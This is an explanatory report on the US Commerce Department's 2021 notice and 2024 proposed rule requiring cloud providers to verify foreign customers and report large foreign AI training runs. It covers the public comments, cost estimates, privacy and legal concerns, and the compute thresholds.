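# The US Commerce Department's 2021 notice on know-your-customer rules for cloud providers

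## What did the Commerce Department ask about cloud customers in 2021, and why?

On September 24, 2021, the US Department of Commerce asked the public how it should require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The questions appeared in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), an advance notice of proposed rulemaking with fifteen numbered questions and no draft rule. Commerce was considering a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, which would require companies to find out who a customer is before and while serving them. Such a duty would be new for cloud companies, though banks have had similar ones for decades. In January 2024, Commerce published draft rules that added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

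The services at issue are called Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS). A provider owns and maintains servers in a data center, and customers rent processing, storage or networking on them and run software of their own choosing. This choice of software distinguishes IaaS from finished online products such as webmail, where customers can only use the program the company supplies. Commerce's press release, *Commerce Department Seeks Input in Development of Cyber Rules* (2021), blurred the distinction by describing IaaS simply as cloud computing. Customers can rent part of a machine (a "virtual private server") or a whole one, and the government's definition also covers free trials.

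### How attackers use rented servers

The government was worried about attackers abroad who rent American servers. Such an attacker opens an account with an American provider, or buys server time from a reseller, which has its own account with the provider and resells the capacity. The attacker uses the rented server to steal data or prepare a way into a power grid, then destroys the evidence, drops the account and rents another server. Investigators need legal process to make a provider hand over customer records, and by the time they have it, they may find only an empty machine and a false name. If the attacker went through a reseller, the provider may never have had the user's name.

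In March 2021, General Paul Nakasone, then director of the National Security Agency, described the same problem. He testified that foreign attackers know American law, use US networks quickly and "come down before a warrant can be issued" (Breaking Defense, *Nakasone Warns Adversaries Hack Unseen In US*, 2021).

How often this happens is much less clear. O'Brien (2021), speaking as President Donald Trump's national security adviser, stated that abuse of American IaaS had played a role in every cyber incident of the previous four years, including the break-ins at the security firm FireEye and the software company SolarWinds, but he gave no figures. Three years later, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, pointed out in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the public still had little information about the exact nature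 of the threat, nearly a decade after the government first declared a cyber emergency. The complaint is fair, because the government's 2021 documents contain neither a count of attacks nor a single case traced from sign-up to theft.

### Executive Order 13984

Trump signed the order behind the notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021), on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The emergency dated from April 2015. Congress had passed no law on identity checks for cloud customers, and the use of IEEPA helps explain why the scheme covers only foreigners, a restriction that later caused much of the trouble.

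Section 1 of the order required Commerce to propose minimum standards for verifying the identity of any foreign person who opens or keeps an account, and to list the records providers would have to keep. The list covers the person's name, address and national identification number; means of payment, including any virtual currency wallet address; email and telephone details; and the internet address, date and time of each access to the account.

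Section 2 allowed Commerce to forbid providers to serve a foreign person, or to attach conditions, if it found reasonable grounds to conclude that the person had a pattern of using American IaaS for attacks or supplying it to attackers. Commerce could also act against everyone located in a foreign country if "any significant number" of people there obtained or resold servers for such purposes. Trump called these powers special measures. Commerce could not use them until 180 days after it had issued final identity rules under section 1.

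Section 5 defines a "United States person" as a citizen, a permanent resident, an entity organized under American law, or anyone located in the United States. A foreign student renting a server from a dormitory in Ohio therefore counts as a US person and would be exempt from the checks while in the country.

Commerce had 180 days to propose regulations, which put the deadline at July 18, 2021. It missed it. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *DOC Publishes IaaS Cybersecurity ANPRM* (2021), the notice went to the White House's regulatory reviewers only on August 6, and they cleared it on September 13. By then Joe Biden was president. He had quickly reversed many of Trump's last orders but kept this one after several large attacks, as Nextgov reported in *Commerce Seeks Comment to Implement Trump Cybersecurity Order on Logging Foreign Actors* (2021). Some observers, Nextgov added,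 linked resellers to an attack on Microsoft's Office 365. (Office 365 is finished software, so the episode is at best a loose fit for a rule about rented servers.)

Even an on-time notice would not have met the deadline. An American agency that wants to bind the public normally publishes a proposed rule with draft text, takes comments, and then publishes a final rule, which has the force of law once it takes effect. Before drafting a rule, an agency can choose to publish an advance notice to gather the information it needs. Treasury published one the same day to ask how it should bring antiquities dealers under money-laundering rules. Commerce's notice imposed no requirements, and anyone who wished to comment could do so by October 25.

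### Checking customers

The fifteen questions fall into four groups: identity checks and exemptions from them (1 to 5), special measures (6 to 11), definitions (12), and general matters (13 to 15). The department received twenty-one comments. ITIF and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby unconnected to the department, wanted the order withdrawn. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that applies economics to regulation, supported it with caveats.

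Question 1b, on whether a provider can check its foreign customers without checking everybody, may be the hardest. A sign-up page does not reveal who is foreign, and if the provider demands papers only from people who say they are, an attacker will claim to be domestic. ITIF's *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* therefore objected first that domestic customers would have to prove they were domestic. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments on the Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* acknowledged the same difficulty but argued that anonymity is one value among several, and that some effect on American business customers should not rule out effective checks. The center wanted Commerce and Congress to consider identity checks on business customers generally.

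Commerce proposed a compromise in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), issued by its export-control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security. Providers would collect basic details from every prospective customer but verify only the foreign ones. A foreign customer could still lie about being American, as ITIF had warned, and the bureau in effect conceded this when it asked whether the collected details would let providers distinguish foreign customers from American ones.

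In question 1d, Commerce asked whether providers knew who was really using their servers when access was sold through resellers, and what it would cost to trace those users and their nationalities. A provider has a contract with the reseller but not with the reseller's customers, so it can learn their names only by requiring the reseller to collect them and trusting it to do so. In an October 2023 order on AI, Biden told Commerce to make providers require their foreign resellers to do these identity checks.

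Then there are forged papers. Commerce acknowledged in question 14 that attackers often obtain fake names and government documents, and asked whether it should put more weight on continuing checks than on checks at sign-up. It also wanted to know how providers catch false identities now (1g), whether a third party might vouch for a customer (1f), and whether other industries had better ways of spotting fraud (15). Commenters on both sides leaned toward continuing checks, though they meant different things by them:

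- The International Center for Law & Economics wanted a minimal set of identity checks at sign-up and a lasting duty to re-verify who the user is.
- The Chamber, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *EO 13984, Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency* (2021), wanted providers to go on watching what accounts do. They already monitor for abnormal behavior, it wrote, and remove illicit accounts when they find them.

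The difference matters because the order aimed both to deter attackers and to help investigators. Watching behavior can stop an attack even when nobody knows the attacker's name, but it doesn't give investigators a name to pursue. Checking identity wouldn't give them a real name either if the attacker used a forged passport. ITIF expected serious attackers to use stolen payment credentials and shell companies, or to buy accounts that someone else had already verified.

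The large providers said much the same. Microsoft and Google Cloud asked Commerce to back away from the plan, arguing that their existing measures against abuse already met the government's aims, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for 'risk-based approach' to prevent abuse* (2021). BSA, the software industry's trade association, argued that anyone able to launch attacks from American servers could also evade the data collection, according to the same article. The companies had an interest in avoiding the requirements, so their claims about their own defenses deserve some skepticism, but Commerce itself had made the point about forgeries.

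Several commenters asked for a risk-based approach instead of fixed rules, so that each provider could design checks to suit its own products and customers. In question 1i, Commerce had raised the possibility of combining the two, with a few listed minimum requirements and discretion beyond them. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed roughly this combination in 2024, and it is probably the industry's largest gain from the process.

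### Privacy, exemptions and foreign subsidiaries

In question 2, Commerce asked how privacy law, especially the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), would affect the record-keeping. American rules would require a provider to collect a European customer's identity number and log-in history and keep them for American investigators. But under the GDPR the provider needs a legal ground for holding such data, and an obligation under a foreign country's law does not by itself provide one. Commerce also asked about limits on how long providers should keep the records, and about other international side effects (question 3).

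The timing made this worse. The US and EU were negotiating a replacement for the Privacy Shield, the agreement under which companies had moved personal data across the Atlantic until the EU's highest court struck it down in 2020. ITIF and the Chamber both warned that the order could unsettle those talks. The Chamber added that European governments were already promoting cloud schemes likely to shut American companies out. ITIF also worried that provider staff would have to check scans of passports and business registrations by hand, in many languages, and that hackers would then have reason to steal them.

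The Chamber had objected in particular to national identification numbers because providers have no dependable way to check them across the world's many systems. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security was persuaded and left the numbers out of the 2024 proposal, calling their verification unduly burdensome and unnecessary. The Bureau answered the GDPR concerns less fully. It said it had tried to keep the rules consistent with international obligations, on the grounds that the law either did not protect the information or allowed an exemption, but it did not specify in its reply to the comments which explanation applied to which record.

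Question 5 asked about exemptions, which the order lets Commerce grant to a provider, or a type of account or customer, that follows good security practice. Commerce asked which industry standards should count, whether an exemption should expire, and whether a provider could assess itself or would need an outside auditor. Many commenters hoped for a published list of best practices that would spare them the cost of the identity rules. Others opposed any exemptions as contrary to the order's purpose. Their objection has some merit, because a provider with excellent monitoring and no customer records may deter attackers but has little to give an investigator after an attack. Commerce sided with the commenters who wanted exemptions and proposed that providers apply for them in writing, though in 2024 it was still asking which practices should qualify.

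In question 12, the only one on definitions, Commerce asked whether the rules should bind foreign subsidiaries of American providers. The order covers an American company's foreign branches, which are legally part of the company, but a subsidiary incorporated in Dublin, for example, is a separate Irish company. Commenters who addressed the question argued that covering subsidiaries would exceed the order. Commerce agreed, and stated in 2024 that a foreign subsidiary is not a US provider. American groups therefore did not have to run US identity checks on the customers of their foreign subsidiaries, unless a subsidiary resold the parent's servers and so counted as a foreign reseller.

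### The banking precedent

In question 13, Commerce asked how the cloud business differs from industries that already have know-your-customer rules. It named two sets of regulations from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering. Both are based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its later amendments.

Section 1 is modeled on the customer due diligence that banks perform. A bank verifies each customer, finds out who owns or controls a company that opens an account, works out what the account is for, and watches for activity that doesn't fit that purpose. Banks also report suspicious transactions to the government. In question 4, Commerce asked whether cloud providers should likewise report suspicious accounts, or whether Commerce should audit the providers or step in only after an attack.

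Section 2 of Trump's order is modeled on section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Section 311 lets Treasury act when it finds that "reasonable grounds exist for concluding" that a foreign country, bank, class of transaction or type of account is of primary money laundering concern (U.S. Code, *Special measures for jurisdictions, financial institutions, or international transactions*), and Trump's order contains the same phrase. Treasury can choose from a range of measures to fit the concern, according to guidance from the federal agency that insures bank deposits (FDIC, 2024). Most of these measures require banks to keep records or report information, and the harshest is a ban. Commerce would get only the harsher measures, which are prohibitions or conditions on holding an account.

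Most of the questions on special measures were about how to apply them. Commerce asked what evidence it should rely on (6), in what form it should publish a finding (7), how long a measure should last (8), whether the order's list of factors was complete (9), and how to weigh security against lost business (10). In question 11, it asked whether a finding against a country should apply to everyone there or only to particular people, and how a provider can tell where a customer is.

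Banking is a fairly good analogy for resellers. A US bank that holds an account for a foreign bank moves money for people it has never met, and a US cloud provider with a foreign reseller likewise rents servers to people it has never met. But the foreign bank is licensed and supervised at home, while a reseller of server time may not be. Banks also check all their customers, so they don't face the problem in question 1b. Finally, a bank account is useful to a criminal only while money passes through it, so the bank has time to notice and something to freeze, but an attacker may need a server for just an afternoon and loses almost nothing by abandoning it.

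ITIF thought special measures would be harmful. It also thought them unnecessary, because Commerce could already put foreign companies on its export blacklist, the Entity List. That argument holds only if renting out a server counts as an export, which was far from settled. Other commenters suggested that Commerce borrow from existing sanctions procedures, and Commerce reported in 2024 that it had done so.

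### How Commerce read the comments

The Bureau of Industry and Security summarized the comments in 2024, giving the total but not naming any commenters. It reported that commenters generally supported requiring providers to verify all prospective customers, though some expected any such rule to fail because attackers are savvy enough to avoid it. Most said the rules would burden providers and wanted Commerce to weigh this burden against the benefit to national security. The bureau also learned that providers collect no uniform set of data at sign-up, though they normally collect an email address and a means of payment.

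The phrase "generally supported" is hard to reconcile with the best-known filings, since ITIF, the Chamber, Microsoft, Google Cloud and BSA all opposed or doubted the identity rules. Those are only five of the twenty-one filings, though, and the summary gives a clue to who filed some of the others. Many commenters urged Commerce to help law enforcement get data held by domain name registries, the organizations that record who owns a web address, because the GDPR had made it harder to obtain. People who pursue counterfeiters and spammers have long complained about this, and they would probably welcome identity checks anywhere online. Commerce did not grant the request. It decided that registering a domain name is not IaaS because the registrar supplies no computing resource.

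The opponents mainly wanted the order withdrawn, which only a president can do, not Commerce. ITIF and the Chamber both asked for this but disagreed about what should replace the order. ITIF saw the most promise in the order's section 3, on voluntary information sharing between providers and government. The Chamber thought section 3 duplicated work already under way through a cybersecurity order that Biden signed in May 2021.

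## What identity checks and anti-abuse duties did the 2024 proposal contain, and would they work?

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required every American cloud provider to write and follow a customer identification program (CIP), a set of procedures for collecting, verifying and keeping customers' identity data. Commerce expected to give providers about a year after a final rule to comply.

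### Opening an account

Suppose a software company in Lisbon wants to rent a server from an American provider. Its founder owns 60 percent, an investor 30 percent, and an employee 10 percent, and a hired director runs it. The provider would first have to decide whether the company and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A beneficial owner is anyone who owns or controls at least 25 percent of a customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. The founder and the investor count, and the director probably does too, though Commerce was still asking what "substantial control" should mean.

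The provider would have to determine whether every applicant, including Americans, was a US person before exempting anyone from the rules. Commerce was inconsistent about how thorough this check had to be. In its explanation of the rule, it wrote that providers need not verify customers who are US persons. But the draft text, which a cautious company lawyer would follow, required "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone claiming to be a US person, and it exempted an account only if the provider had verified the claim.

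The provider would next collect the Lisbon company's name, address, country of organization and beneficial owners, and the places from which the company would use the server. The provider would also need an email address, a telephone number, and the means and source of payment, such as a card number or virtual currency wallet. It would log the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which the company reached the account, with the date and time of each visit.

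Before opening a company's account, the provider would verify the identities of the company and its foreign beneficial owners through documents, other means or both. The draft required only procedures that let the provider form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, and did not list acceptable documents.

If the checks failed, the provider would follow its own written policy on when to refuse or close an account. The policy could let a customer use an account with restricted permissions or closer monitoring while the checks continued. Commerce asked whether it should allow such early access. The policy would also have to offer some redress to honest customers who failed the checks or had their identities stolen.

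The provider would have to keep the identity data, a copy or description of any documents, and an account of how it had verified them. It would keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. It would also have to recheck customers' information periodically.

### Resellers, certification and penalties

If the Lisbon company bought its server time from a foreign reseller, the reseller would do the checking under its own CIP. The American provider would have to make sure the program existed and met the same standards, and give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request. If there were evidence that the reseller was neglecting its program or making no good-faith effort to prevent attacks, the provider would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not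 fixed the problem.

As drafted, the rule would let foreign resellers keep their customer records. Commerce would receive a reseller's procedures and some statistics, but an investigator might still have to ask a company abroad for a customer's name. The rule would make it more likely that someone had that name, but this is a smaller improvement than it first appears. American resellers would count as providers themselves and could adopt their supplier's program by agreement.

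Each provider would certify its program to Commerce every year and describe how it verified customers and detected attacks. It would also list its foreign resellers, report how many foreign customers it had failed to verify, and give a date for shutting off each account that remained unverified. Commerce could inspect programs and request audits.

The draft also set out how Commerce would use special measures, the bans or conditions on foreign customers that Trump's order had authorized. The Secretary would consult other departments and publish an unclassified finding, and the measure would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce extended it. Commerce was inconsistent about when measures would start. In its explanation, Commerce said findings would take effect 30 days after publication. The draft text imposed a measure immediately but gave providers 180 days before they had to act on it, so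 an attacker named in a finding could have had six months' notice.

Civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Anyone who willfully broke the rules risked a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

### The alternative to identity checks

A provider could avoid the CIP by persuading the Secretary that it ran a good Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program (ADP). Under an ADP, the provider would look for "red flags", signs that someone may be using an account for an attack. These signs include suspicious identity papers, unusual activity on a server, and warnings from victims or the police. The provider would decide how to respond, for example by watching the account, contacting the customer or shutting the account down. Senior management would have to approve the program and help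 oversee it.

When deciding whether to grant an exemption, the Secretary would also consider whether the provider helped investigators and joined other companies in sharing data about attacks. The exemption would cover only the CIP and the related reporting and inspections. An exempt provider would still have to comply with special measures and report foreign customers' large AI training runs, and it could still face penalties.

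Industry much preferred the ADP to the CIP. Eleven associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), whose members include Amazon and Google, asked Commerce in a joint letter to emphasize the ADP instead, writing that many of their companies already ran such defenses.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized web hosts, data centers and domain registrars, supported the idea of an exemption but objected to the draft terms. Commerce had set no deadline for deciding on applications, gave little guidance on what would pass, and could revoke an exemption at any time. In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked for similar changes: time to build a program, a list of minimum elements, and due process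 before revocation. These complaints seem fair, because few firms would invest in a program that Commerce could reject or cancel without stated standards.

### The cost estimate

The Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that its proposal would cost American companies between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide largely because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low estimate is based on 25 core providers, and the high estimate adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country, though Commerce acknowledged that most of these resellers probably do not resell IaaS.

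Commerce assumed that each firm would have to check 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year. Each check would take about 20 minutes of a manager's time and cost $39, based on a rate of $118 an hour including benefits and overhead.

Commerce's estimates of how many accounts companies would check look much too low. Its low estimate assumes that 20 firms would check 100 new accounts each per year (the other five were assumed to have suitable programs already). That is 2,000 accounts a year for the entire industry, in a market that Commerce described as dominated by four large providers. In both the low and the high estimate, companies spend more on updating their written programs than on checking customers.

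As an illustration, take a single provider with one million new foreign accounts a year. The million is an assumption, not an estimate for any real company:

1,000,000 accounts × $39 = $39 million a year

That is more than half of Commerce's high estimate of $71.5 million for checking customers at all 1,837 firms. At 20 minutes each, the checks would take about 160 full-time employees. A large provider would presumably automate much of the work and pay less per account, but it would also have to identify which applicants are American, and this calculation excludes them.

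The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the $39 estimate was far too low and cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. Banks look into more than identity, so the comparison probably overstates the cost of identity checks. The coalition had a stronger objection to Commerce's estimate for setting up a program. One member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million. Commerce had allowed $9,440 for 80 hours of a manager's time to write the program, and nothing for rebuilding the sign-up system.

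Commerce put no figure on the benefits, and wrote that it lacked the data to give them a precise monetary value to compare with the costs. It also could not say how many attacks involve rented American servers.

### Would attackers get past the checks?

The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of industry executives that advises the president, had already studied the plan in *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023). The committee concluded that identity checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers, as quoted by the Internet Infrastructure Coalition. It expected the trade in false identities to grow to meet demand. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the committee also thought the hackers who most worry the government, including those working for foreign states, would easily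 get around the checks.

Stolen accounts are a further problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust criminal market in stolen login details for cloud accounts, many of them dormant. Someone who buys such an account never goes through sign-up, so the provider's verified records would lead investigators to the victim. Periodic rechecks might catch some stolen accounts, but probably not before the attacker had moved on.

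The checks could still help. Even a customer who gives a false name may leave a payment trail or an IP address that connects several accounts. Attackers who discard servers quickly would need a steady supply of false identities, which cost money. If some of them moved to foreign providers, as the coalition predicted, they would lose some of their cover, since attackers rent American servers partly to make their traffic look domestic and to evade government surveillance. But American investigators would lose the help of American providers.

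Neither Commerce nor the coalition offered data on abuse at a hosting company before and after it introduced identity checks. NSTAC reported that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous studies of the trade-offs between ways of trying to tell foreign abusers from domestic ones. The coalition cited this lack of evidence against the rule, and it is fair to expect an agency to produce evidence before it imposes costs. But without such evidence, the committee's pessimism rests on expert judgment from an industry with an interest in the answer. The most plausible guess is that the checks would hinder careless criminals and do little against well-funded state hackers.

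### Privacy

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-liberties group, supported the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American servers but worried about the data that providers would collect. It pointed out that few documents prove someone is a US person. A passport or green card does, and a birth certificate might, but a driver's license does not, because foreign visitors can get one.

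CDT did not address the rule that anyone located in the United States also counts as a US person, but that rule does not help the provider much. A passport does not show where its holder is, and an attacker can route traffic through an American IP address.

CDT expected many providers to keep copies of Americans' documents to protect themselves in an audit. The draft did not require this, but a company facing large fines might well do it. CDT proposed requiring providers to destroy the documents promptly after confirming that a customer was a US person. Commerce had asked about secure deletion, so this objection looks fairly easy to meet.

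The coalition proposed a simpler way to exempt Americans from identity checks. For products aimed at large business customers, a provider could treat an applicant as a US person based on an American IP address, an American billing address or the applicant's own statement. For mass-market products, the coalition wanted no CIP requirements. This would solve the privacy problem by removing most of the checks. An attacker could avoid them by falsely claiming to be American or by renting a cheap mass-market server.

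Foreign customers would have less protection. CDT objected that the two-year retention rule applied to all of them regardless of risk, and that the stored data would attract hackers. It also saw a conflict with the GDPR, which in many circumstances requires companies to delete personal data they are not using. CCIA and its co-signatories feared renewed tension over the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, the successor to the Privacy Shield. Commerce wanted the records kept for two years because investigators might need them if an account later came under suspicion. That is a good reason to keep some data, but it does not show that providers need to keep every foreign customer's log-in history.

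### How much of the internet would the rule cover?

Under the draft, a service counted as IaaS only if customers could use it to run software "that is not predefined". In its explanation, Commerce stretched this to include three services that do not obviously fit:

- content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors;
- proxy services, which pass on a user's traffic and can hide where it came from;
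- domain name resolution, which turns a web address into the numerical address of a server.

The coalition replied that customers of these services do not run their own software on them. It feared that the rule would also cover virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic and are used by people under repressive governments to protect themselves. Those people are foreign, so providers would have to verify their identities or turn them away.

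Some supporters of regulation wanted it to reach even further. In a February 2022 comment, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the Hollywood studios, had argued for a definition that, by the coalition's account, covered all domain registration, online advertising and payment processing. Commerce rejected at least the inclusion of domain registration.

The coalition warned that people would have to prove their identity to start a blog. This seems exaggerated, because someone who picks a template and types text is not running software in any ordinary sense. Its concern about VPNs is more serious, since Commerce had named proxy services without defining them. The coalition suggested limiting the rule to services where the customer fully controls software that could harm other systems. That limit would be clearer, but it would exclude proxies, which attackers also use to hide.

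### Lost business and legal authority

CCIA and the coalition both expected foreign customers to leave for providers that require less information. The coalition thought business customers were especially likely to leave because they would have to disclose who owns them and keep that information current. According to The Record, NSTAC warned that Chinese cloud companies could benefit substantially. CCIA and the coalition did not estimate in their filings how many customers would leave. A small customer can switch easily, but a company that has built its systems around one provider would find moving expensive and might prefer to provide the information.

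The coalition also doubted that Commerce had the legal power to issue the rule. The proposal relied on IEEPA, which covers only dealings with a foreign interest, but it would have required providers to question Americans too. Commerce could answer that companies already screen American customers to comply with sanctions under the same statute. The analogy is imperfect because sanctions rules generally forbid dealing with certain people and let companies decide how to check, whereas the proposal prescribed the checks.

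IEEPA also bars the president from regulating the cross-border flow of "information or informational materials", even indirectly. Commerce's broad definition made the rule easier to challenge on this ground because it included proxy services, which do little except carry information, whereas renting out a server is not obviously a flow of information.

Finally, the coalition argued that Commerce had neither counted the full costs nor shown that the checks would work, so a court could strike the rule down as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. Courts often defer to agencies on national security, but Commerce would have had trouble defending an estimate that went as low as 2,000 new accounts a year.

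## How would AI training have been reported, and is computing power a good test?

The 2024 proposal would also have required American cloud providers to tell Commerce when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model. This requirement had little to do with false names at sign-up. It came from Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and Trump revoked in January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

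In section 4.2(c) of the order (Federal Register, 2023), Biden gave Commerce 90 days to propose the reporting rule. The identity checks by foreign resellers come from section 4.2(d). Biden based both sections on the cyber emergency declared in 2015, which Trump had also used in 2021. The White House described them to Congress as additional record-keeping and reporting requirements for foreigners who use American servers.

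This legal basis explains why the rule covered only foreigners, and only models that could help with cyberattacks rather than dangerous AI in general. A foreign developer's cloud provider would report to the government on the developer's behalf. American developers would report their own large models under a separate requirement, section 4.2(a), which relied on a different statute, the Defense Production Act.

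### What a provider would have reported

Draft section 7.308 of the Department of Commerce proposal required a report on any "covered transaction", meaning one by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. "Transaction" included any transfer of value, even one that the parties had only proposed. Commerce gave four examples:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a covered model on an American provider's machines.
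- An American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train a covered model.
- An American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, then learns partway through that the model will meet the conditions after all.
- An American company trains a covered model for a foreign client on equipment housed in someone else's building. The company reports, and the building's owner does not.

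A provider would have to report a covered transaction once it had "knowledge" of it. Commerce took the term from its export rules, under which knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and anyone who deliberately avoids the facts is treated as knowing them. This standard does not by itself require providers to inspect what customers run, but Commerce evidently expected them to look, since each would also have to describe in its annual certification the tools it used to detect reportable training runs.

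The provider would have to report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A signed agreement was enough to trigger a report, so many reports would arrive before training began, and providers would give "anticipated" start and completion dates on the form. Commerce could then request more information, which the provider would have another 15 days to supply. Section 7.308 gave Commerce no power to stop the training run, though other parts of the draft allowed it to recommend precautions to the provider or review the deal under older rules on technology supply chains.

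The report would include much the same customer details as the CIP, along with the estimated number of computations and the kind of AI chip. It would also cover how the trained model's weights were protected and any security breach in the previous four years that had exposed weights or source code. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Commerce did not make clear whether it wanted the provider's security record or the customer's.

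If it meant the customer's, the provider would have to ask the customer and then certify the answer as "true, correct, and complete". A signed certification from the customer would be the obvious solution, but Section 7.308 neither required customers to provide one nor protected a provider that relied on one in good faith. Commerce estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, the same as an identity check. That looks optimistic for a form that includes a four-year security history, though few providers would have had many reports to file.

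Foreign resellers would send their reports to the American provider within 15 days, and the provider would pass them to Commerce. These deadlines could conflict, because a reseller's 15 days could start when it learned of a training run, while the provider's 30 days started with the transaction. If a reseller discovered a run 40 days after the transaction, the provider would already be late. A provider with evidence that a reseller was not reporting would have to ask for proof of compliance or a remedy, and suspend service if the reseller still failed to comply.

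### Which models would have counted?

The rule applied to large AI models that could help with some part of a cyberattack and that met the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or had other "technical parameters of concern". A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of weights that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk. Commerce's list of ways a model could help an attacker included finding software flaws, choosing targets, tricking people into giving up passwords and spreading disinformation.

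This definition is too vague for a provider to use. Almost any competent language model can write a deceptive email, and Commerce did not say which technical parameters were "of concern". A provider also can't test a model's capabilities before the customer has trained it.

Commerce planned to decide later which models would count. It would publish the technical conditions in "interpretive rules", and those conditions might include a minimum amount of computing power. The 2024 definition contained no such minimum, so commenters were judging a reporting duty without knowing whom it would affect. Agencies can generally issue interpretive rules without asking for public comment, but such rules normally explain the law and do not create new obligations. Commerce nevertheless called its future conditions "binding", and a provider could have challenged that in court.

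### The order's interim test

The order did contain numbers, for use until Commerce set its own. A model would count if it met both of these conditions:

- Training it required more than 10^26 operations, that is, individual calculations such as one multiplication or addition.
- The training took place on a cluster of machines in a single data center, joined by fast network links, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

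A cluster of exactly that size, running at full speed, would reach the first number in under two weeks:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real training runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40 percent of full speed, the run would take about 29 days.

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, has a specified peak of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common setting for training. A cluster would need about 101,000 of them to reach 10^20 operations per second. At 8-bit precision, which stores numbers more coarsely, the chip is twice as fast, so the cluster would need only about 51,000. The order did not name a precision, so the same cluster could meet the threshold or fall short depending on which one the provider used.

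Requiring both conditions also left a gap for customers willing to train more slowly. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, estimated that reaching 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent of full speed, though the chip's specification suggests that about 38,000 would be enough. Either cluster falls short of 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the run would have met the first condition but not the second. The second condition seems to depend on the size of the whole cluster, however, so a customer who rented 38,000 chips within a much larger one might still have met it.

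American developers could not avoid reporting in this way. Their interim threshold was 10^26 operations on any cluster, or 10^23 if they trained the model mainly on biological data. The 10^20 figure applied separately to owners of large clusters, who had to report those clusters. It is not obvious why Biden combined the two conditions for foreign customers.

### The case for counting computing power

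The argument for a computing-power test is that training the most capable models takes so much hardware that a cloud provider is almost certain to notice. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, made this case in detail shortly before Biden's order and credited Microsoft and other researchers with proposing the idea earlier. Providers bill by the hour for each chip, so they can estimate the number of operations from a customer's bill without looking at the customer's code or data.

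Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to be far below the threshold and a few developers to be far above it. Orders for thousands of chips usually go through a sales team, so the provider can check the customer in advance. For customers whose use grows gradually, they proposed warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

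An H100 chip running at 40 percent of full speed would take about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. Prices vary, but assuming $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million. A customer would not spend that much by accident, and the provider could afford to investigate them far more thoroughly than with the $39 check Commerce had in mind for ordinary accounts.

The 2024 proposal only partly matched what these researchers wanted. Egan and Heim suggested light checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones for the few above the computing threshold. They also wanted the option to cover American developers and companies that train models on their own machines. Heim and colleagues noted the criticism of identity checks on all foreign customers but chose not to analyze those checks, limiting their argument to the largest AI projects. This research therefore supports the reporting duty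 much better than it supports the customer identification program (CIP).

### Can providers tell what customers are doing?

A provider knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the size of any training run. Most customers fall so far below 10^26 operations that the provider can rule them out from billing records alone. The few very large customers are harder to judge, because they might be training a model or running a finished one for millions of users.

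Heim and colleagues argued that large AI training runs leave different traces from other computing work. They keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between the chips and little to the internet. Six cloud providers, large and small, told the researchers that cloud companies often already collect this kind of data to improve their services. A provider could also ask customers to declare what they were doing, compare the declarations with the data, and follow up on doubtful cases.

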